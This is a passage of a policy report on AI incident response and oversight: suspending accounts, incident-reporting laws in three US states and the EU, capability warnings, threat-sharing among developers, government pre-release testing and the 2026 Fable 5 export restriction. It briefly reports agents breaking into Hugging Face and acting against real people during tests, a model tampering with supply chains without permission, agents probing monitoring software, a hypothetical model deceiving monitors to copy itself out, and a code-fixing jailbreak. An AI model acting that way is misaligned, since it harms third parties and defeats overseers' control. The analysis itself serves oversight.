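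As the first row shows, a developer who applied the formula mechanically could justify suspending almost anyone. The classifier described earlier raises 10,000 false alarms a day, so it would then shut out thousands of honest users daily. A person who loses access may also lose work or miss a deadline, which $50 an hour may not cover. Eslamimehr would let software block a dangerous answer immediately but require human review before any measure against the person. That seems the best rule for most accounts, except that when an attack is already under way, suspension should come first and review soon afterwards.

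While responding to an attack on its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem but did not argue against safeguards.

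Withdrawing a model completely would have the same effect on every defender using it. Developers can reduce that harm by keeping a tested fallback available and giving verified incident responders a fast way to regain access. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

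## Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

After containing an incident, a developer has to decide whom to tell. Public authorities need to know what happened and whether anyone is in danger. Hospitals and software companies need warning when attackers may soon gain new capabilities. Other developers need details to help them recognise the same attacker in their own logs. Different rules apply to each kind of disclosure, and only incident reports have legal deadlines measured in hours or days.

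| | Incident reports | Capability warnings | Threat information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer sends | The date, a short account of the event and why it qualifies | Evidence that a model can do something newly dangerous | Jailbreaks, signs of an attacker, suspicious patterns of accounts |
| Who receives it | State agencies, the EU's AI Office | State agencies, and federal agencies if the developer volunteers | Other developers in the Frontier Model Forum |
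| How fast | Between 24 hours and 15 days | Usually every three months under state law; otherwise no deadline | No published deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests in the three states | The same exemption for state filings | An agreement among the members |
| What the recipient can do | Review the report and alert other agencies | Test the model, warn defenders, prepare | Search its own logs, close accounts, retrain classifiers |

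### Reporting duties in three states and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Two similar laws take effect on 1 January 2027: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and all three use the same definition of a critical safety incident, the kind of event a developer has to report. Any of these counts:

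- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without authorization, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

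A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

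In the EU, the duty to report incidents comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems. The deadlines for this duty are in the safety and security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, though not conclusive proof.

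| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including copied weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
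| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same | No separate limit |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that |

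When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. A developer in California might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating. In New York and Illinois, a developer cannot postpone the deadline by investigating once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suspicion can also be enough under the EU code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reasonably suspects its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

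The state reports are short. California's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can write that much in 72 hours and correct it afterwards. The EU expects more detail, and according to MLex (2025), the Commission published a template in November 2025 to make the reports consistent.

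None of the three state reporting provisions lets the recipient order a developer to shut down a model. California's emergency office must review each report, and it or the Attorney General may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may also write rules that require more information, including what happened after an incident.

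All three states also let a federal reporting rule replace their own if it is at least as strict. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer that follows the federal rule to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California does not require this, so its emergency office could stop learning about incidents if Congress or a federal agency adopted such a rule.

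### If someone copies the weights

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states and has signed the EU code. At 9:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027, it discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of its best model, though nobody has been hurt so far.

Under California's definition, copying the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the first part does not apply. The loss-of-control part also requires an injury. The deception part does not apply either, because a person took the weights and the model deceived nobody.

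The theft does not fall under the catastrophic-risk part, because the loss has to arise from an incident in which the model itself did one of the three listed things, and here the model did nothing. This is true even though the statute counts intangible property and the developer may value its weights at more than $1 billion. The developer therefore has no duty to report the theft in California, or in New York and Illinois, which use the same wording.

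The EU code requires the theft to be reported by 6 March, because its five-day category explicitly includes copying weights.

In a variant of this case, the thief has used the stolen model to attack a hospital, injuring a patient, and the developer learns of the theft, the attack and the injury at the same time.

| | Nobody hurt | A patient injured |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report required | 16 March |
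| New York | No report required | 9:00 on 4 March |
| Illinois | No report required | 9:00 on 4 March |
| EU code | 6 March | 6 March |

If the thief is still attacking hospitals, there may be an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer then has until 9:00 on 2 March to tell the police or another suitable authority in all three states. The EU also has a 15-day limit for reporting the injury, but the five-day limit for reporting the copied weights expires first.

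The harm may also come later. If the developer discovers the theft on 1 March and learns of the injury on 20 April, the reports are due on 23 April in New York and Illinois and on 5 May in California. By 20 April the thief has had the model for at least 50 days, and the state has lost the chance to warn hospitals before the attack. The developer may never learn of the injury, because it cannot monitor the stolen copy.

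The state laws would require a theft without injuries to be reported only in unusual cases, for example if a model deceived its developer's monitors to copy itself out and so raised the catastrophic risk. This is the most serious gap in the laws, because a government can do the most good if it hears of a theft early.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have avoided this gap. It covered theft of model weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this version brought some key definitions into line with California's. A common definition helps companies that operate in both states, but the one New York gave up was better.

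The whistleblower chapter of California's own statute also uses a wider definition, which covers copied weights that result in "damage to, or loss of, property", as well as death or injury. But that definition only helps decide which employees the chapter protects, and it creates no duty to report.

New York may be able to correct the definition's effects without a new law. Its office can consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and a rule on stolen weights seems to qualify. A developer might challenge the rule in court as an attempt to rewrite the statute. Until such a rule exists, a developer that discovers a theft should still call the FBI and CISA.

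### Warnings about new capabilities

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, while a capability warning can come months earlier, when a test shows that a model could help an attacker in a new way.

The closest thing to a legal duty is the summary that large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send to all three states. It covers any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and is due every three months by default. California lets developers set another reasonable schedule themselves, while New York's office has to agree to one. Both states restrict access to these summaries.

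A developer that found a dangerous ability the day after filing a summary could wait three months, until the next one, to report it, which is a long delay for a warning. The summary also covers only internal use, so it might leave out what criminals could do with the model after release. The state agencies that receive the summary would have to pass it on quickly for it to help a hospital or a software company.

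*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues at IAPS, proposes a faster system. It adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but reports describe model abilities instead of software flaws. "Finders", such as developers and outside testers, send evidence of a dangerous ability to a coordinator. The coordinator judges which reports matter and passes them to "defenders", the government agencies and companies that can study the problem and respond. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture of both.

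Suppose that in March an unfinished version of Model K, the hypothetical coding model, completes an attack on an imitation hospital network, with release planned for June. The developer sends the coordinator the test results and its estimate of how much skill a user would need. The coordinator asks a second team to repeat the test. If the result holds, the coordinator warns health agencies and the makers of the affected hospital software, who then have most of the three months to prepare. Without this reporting system, they might not learn of the ability until the day of release.

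A warning can also help attackers, because if they learn that one model can do something, they know it is worth trying with others. The coordinator can limit this by telling hospitals which systems to repair without revealing the attack method. The system suits cyber capabilities best, because a software flaw has an obvious owner who can patch it. A general ability to design a pathogen is a harder problem because it has no such owner. Defenders might need years to build up vaccines or the screening of DNA orders, so a warning would give them relatively little time.

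The proposed system also needs someone to run it. Executive Order 14110 had required developers to give the government their safety test results. Those results could have supplied many of the reports, but the requirement ended with the order in January 2025. Nobody has since built the full system, though parts of it exist in the voluntary arrangements under Executive Order 14409, which let developers show a model to the government before release.

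### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In section 2(d) of the same order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president told the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

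If two AI companies and a bank all plan to scan the same open-source program, the clearinghouse can divide the work so that they don't repeat one another's scans, which the order calls deconflicting. It then checks that reported flaws are real and ranks them. A flaw in software that runs 3,000 water systems would presumably rank above one in an abandoned game. The clearinghouse also coordinates repairs and the distribution of patches.

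K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the public launch to 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, had already begun receiving and ranking flaws from several industries and coordinating the checking of scans. It gave no figures for flaws received or confirmed, or for patches distributed, so the launch shows that the process is running but not that it has made software safer.

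Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right. Open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so they hardly need another source of findings. They could use a single ranked list, fewer duplicates and, above all, more people to write patches, but section 2(d) does not provide those people.

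Funding for the clearinghouse is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Gold Eagle differs from the early-warning system that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, although both have a central clearinghouse. The order assigns Gold Eagle to deal with flaws in ordinary software, not to collect warnings about what a new model can do or reports of stolen weights. Reporting an incident to Gold Eagle also would not satisfy a state reporting law unless the state had accepted a federal rule as a substitute.

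### Exchange among developers

Attackers who lose an account with one provider can move to another. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, gives developers a way to warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break in or misuse a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

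Suppose one member closes 40 accounts that were using a new jailbreak to write attack programs. It can send the others the wording of the jailbreak, the accounts' network addresses and the times they were active. The others can then test the jailbreak on their own models, search their logs for the addresses and retrain their classifiers. This can happen within hours if the companies already have a secure channel and have settled the legal terms.

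Members also have reasons to withhold information. Reporting a jailbreak exposes a weakness in the product to competitors, and reporting a dangerous capability may reveal an unreleased model. Competition law limits what rivals can discuss, so the companies have to keep safety warnings separate from prices and release plans. The Forum has no power to make members share anything, and outsiders cannot easily check how much members share.

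Restricted membership also limits warning channels. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence about the same attack for four days before they connected it. A channel among large model developers might not have helped, because the victim was a platform that hosts other people's models. Lessons about failures are the most useful to others, but also the most embarrassing to share. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) recommended that developers study the misuse they missed as well as the misuse they caught, and share the lessons across the whole AI supply chain.

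Sharing can also spread mistakes. If a provider closes 1,000 accounts and 5% of the closures are wrong, 50 honest people lose access to one service. If five other companies copy the list of closed accounts, those people may lose access to six services. A company that receives such a list should use it to decide which accounts to review, and close an account only if it finds misuse in its own logs.

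### What is known about filings

There is no official public count of critical safety incidents yet. California's emergency office must produce annual anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029. Until then, the public learns of an incident report only if the developer or an official discloses it.

Published accounts of the serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 mention no injuries and describe damage far below $1 billion. The only part of California's definition likely to apply is the part about a model deceiving its developer. Even for the attack on Hugging Face, lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Developers may therefore have been free not to report some of the year's best-known AI incidents.

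For the same reason, a low number in California's first summary could mean either that little went wrong or that what went wrong fell outside the definition. The office could make the summary more informative by also stating how many of the reports it received did not qualify.

### Leaks, lawsuits and overloaded agencies

Developers worry that an agency will leak what they send it. The state exemptions from public-records requests keep journalists and competitors from demanding the reports, but don't protect the reports from hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. In November an intruder got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' confidential reports of suspicious transactions, according to Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline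 after cybersecurity incident*. Investigators had found no evidence that the main databases of reports were breached. Nothing connects the case with Gold Eagle, but the Treasury is also in charge of the clearinghouse.

The best way to protect sensitive details in an incident report is to leave them out. An agency does not need the text of a jailbreak or the design of a security system to know that someone has copied a model's weights. The developer can file a short statement and keep the technical evidence on its own computers, where officials can inspect it.

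FinCEN also shows how reporting can overwhelm an agency. US banks filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Banks risk a penalty for failing to report but almost none for reporting too much, so they have a strong incentive to file when in doubt. The state AI laws are more likely to produce too few reports than too many, because few developers train models above the threshold and their definition of an incident excludes nearly everything short of injury or disaster. Even if the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum each reported two near misses a week, an agency would receive 624 reports a year, which a small team could read.

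Fear of liability is the best-founded objection. In Illinois, developers report to the Attorney General, who can also sue them under the same law. In California, the emergency office receives the reports but may forward them. None of the three reporting provisions bars a prosecutor or an injured person from using a report against the company that filed it. The European Commission, however, does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

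Aviation has dealt with the same fear for decades. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish the people who file them, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The system works partly because NASA can't punish anyone.

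Only part of aviation's approach to incident reporting carries over to AI. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. A developer also has far more lawyers than a pilot and can do far more damage, so a promise of immunity might protect a company that had ignored obvious warnings.

Cybersecurity law offers narrower protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded US companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, provided they followed the law's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal data. It did not excuse the poor security that might have let the attackers in. Congress also gave the law an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so companies could not be certain of the protection.

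For AI, the states could combine these approaches. A developer would still have to report serious harm and stolen weights, and reporting would not give it immunity for the conduct that led to them. It could report near misses to a separate body with no power to sue. Courts would be barred from treating those reports as evidence of fault, but prosecutors could still use logs and witnesses obtained independently. A company that discovered an agent probing its monitoring software could then warn others the same day, without asking its lawyers whether the warning might be used in a lawsuit.

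## Government testing before release and government power to restrict a model

The state agencies that receive incident reports cannot order a developer to shut down its model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export control law to do something close to ordering a shutdown. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary government testing and disclaimed any new power to license AI models.

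### How a government test works

Government testing begins with a voluntary agreement between a developer and a government institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

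Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, when the model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could write one for someone who finds a jailbreak. Testers may also attack the finished version to learn how well its safeguards work.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. This lets developers benefit from secret knowledge about weapons that they could not get by hiring experts. But officials may be unable to tell a developer exactly what they found.

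The results are meant to lead to voluntary improvements, so the developer decides what to change and when to release. CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release, and it is a research body, not a regulator.

Testing a model with weakened safeguards is itself risky. AISI gives agents access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its security staff detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a similar test. On 1 October, AISI described changes to its security. Governments that want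 early access to dangerous models have to contain them at least as well as the developers do.

The American public sees little of CAISI's work on American models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI had to take down its May announcement shortly after publishing it. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials later told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June executive order. CAISI has still published assessments of Chinese models.

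### What published evaluations measured

AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* after Anthropic announced the model in April. One of its two kinds of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to a summary by the security blog AppSec Adventures (2026). No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

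The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

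The number of steps varied widely between attempts. The three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps ((220 − 96)/7), not much more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from the attempts that the model finished. With only ten attempts, the true success rate is also uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%.

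AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase alone could be due to chance. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can be meaningfully more capable. A government that tests an unfinished version may therefore underestimate how capable the released model will be.

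The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with some access to them. So the results are a better guide to the risk to a small company with weak security than to a bank whose staff monitor its network around the clock.

CAISI combines several tests into one score. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves 5% of tasks of a given difficulty would solve about 34% of them after such a gain. CAISI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI found the same on its short tasks, but on its longer simulations GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Agreement between two governments' testers is stronger evidence than either result alone, and it is especially useful because developers have an interest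 in how their rivals' models score.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In the order he signed on 2 June 2026, Trump gave the main responsibility for testing cyber ability to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. The text in the Federal Register allows for three steps, which the developer of Model K, the hypothetical coding model, might follow like this:

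1. **Designation.** The developer asks the government whether Model K is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure its cyber ability with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
2. **Government access.** If Model K is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms are supposed to protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
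3. **Early access for partners.** The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although many news reports describe them as a period before public release. If partners receive Model K on 1 May and the public on 1 June, the government could have it from 1 April, 61 days before the public does.

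Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot treat section 3 as a licensing power, but they keep any powers that other laws give them. Section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. A model whose main fault was its behaviour would not qualify either. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra tampered with software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. A benchmark of ability would not necessarily reveal this tendency.

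The order gives CAISI no named role. The other agencies only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the government was reducing CAISI's role or redefining it.

### What followed the order

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing |
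| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access to both models; Anthropic withdraws them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8–9 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI launches it |
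| 1 August | Agencies meet the deadline for the voluntary framework |
| 4 August | Officials show the framework to invited companies |
| Early November | The administration still refuses to publish it |

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

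Lutnick's order restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed the service to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick first eased the controls two weeks later, and only for Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". According to 9to5Mac, he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, citing Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

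Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to hold back a full release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began with a preview for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". It released the model broadly 13 days after the preview began.

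OpenAI was apparently free to refuse, since nobody has reported a formal order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, made the connection fairly explicit at a House hearing in July. He warned that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models from companies that stray from the path in the order (S&P Global, 2026).

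### Competing accounts of why Fable 5 was stopped

Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier of computing power, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, describes a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and which had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

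Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding look somewhat more serious. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, this jailbreak added almost no marginal risk.

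The administration's account concerns Anthropic's conduct as much as the flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

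In the letter, Lutnick cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence services, but gave no details of the threat. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no assessment that would reconcile these statements.

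In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions two other theories about the reason for the order. One is that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. That might explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but Froman offers no evidence for the theory. The other is that the order continued an older dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. His remarks show hostility to Anthropic, but they don't establish that it caused the order.

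The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question. Anthropic named the models it had tested, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat them. The evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic first refused a reasonable request, and both sides could be partly right. Officials may also have feared that one narrow bypass meant others would follow. But the new classifier introduced before the reopening targeted the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, but would not necessarily have stopped a different jailbreak. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

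### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The department can tell a company that it now needs a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. According to Kessler, the letter also does not have to go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

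Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is legally an export to that person's home country.

Model weights fit this scheme fairly well, because anyone who receives a copy has the technology itself. An API customer receives only the model's answers, so the dispute is about whether sending those answers "releases" the model.

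The case against treating remote access to a model as an export is strong. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release.

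Commerce could reply that access is more valuable than it looks because of distillation, in which a customer who collects enough of a model's answers uses them to train an imitation. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chatbot reply a deemed export.

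Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a different argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information necessary for building regulated cyberattack tools. This avoids the problem of "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including help with spreadsheets and essays. To defend such a broad ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

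Another weakness of the letter is that it restricts foreigners from every country, although one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and may be the better legal basis.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Based on the arguments so far, Commerce has good grounds for controlling weights but poor grounds for controlling ordinary remote use. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Even a company with a good legal case will usually comply first if it has ninety minutes to decide and its managers could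 face criminal penalties.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it. Trump had classified the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" something to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), companies at the August meeting could read the final version but not photograph or scan it, so they were working partly from memory.

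The public therefore knows about the framework mostly from unnamed people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

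Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. AISI's results on the two versions of Mythos Preview support this by showing that an early version can look weaker than the final one. But if testers find a problem 30 days before release, the company has little time to retrain the model, and its employees may already have been using it for months. A short early test followed by a fuller one near release would address both problems.

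Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters most for these models. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include open-weight models. In any case, a voluntary American process would have little influence over Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models.

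Smaller companies fear that the secrecy favours large ones. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published. Companies that have read the rules can plan releases around them, while newcomers have to guess whether the framework will cover their models. However, companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework and avoid a month's delay. The disadvantage is greatest for a small developer whose model turns out more advanced than expected.

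The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on a public benchmark and attackers could learn from it which abilities worry the government most. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who reviews a model, how long they have, how they choose partners and how a developer can object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its evaluation framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

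On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the text of the AI testing framework, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis. It had received no records by 1 September, when it sued. In November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was still withholding these details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

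### Whether the voluntary system is really licensing

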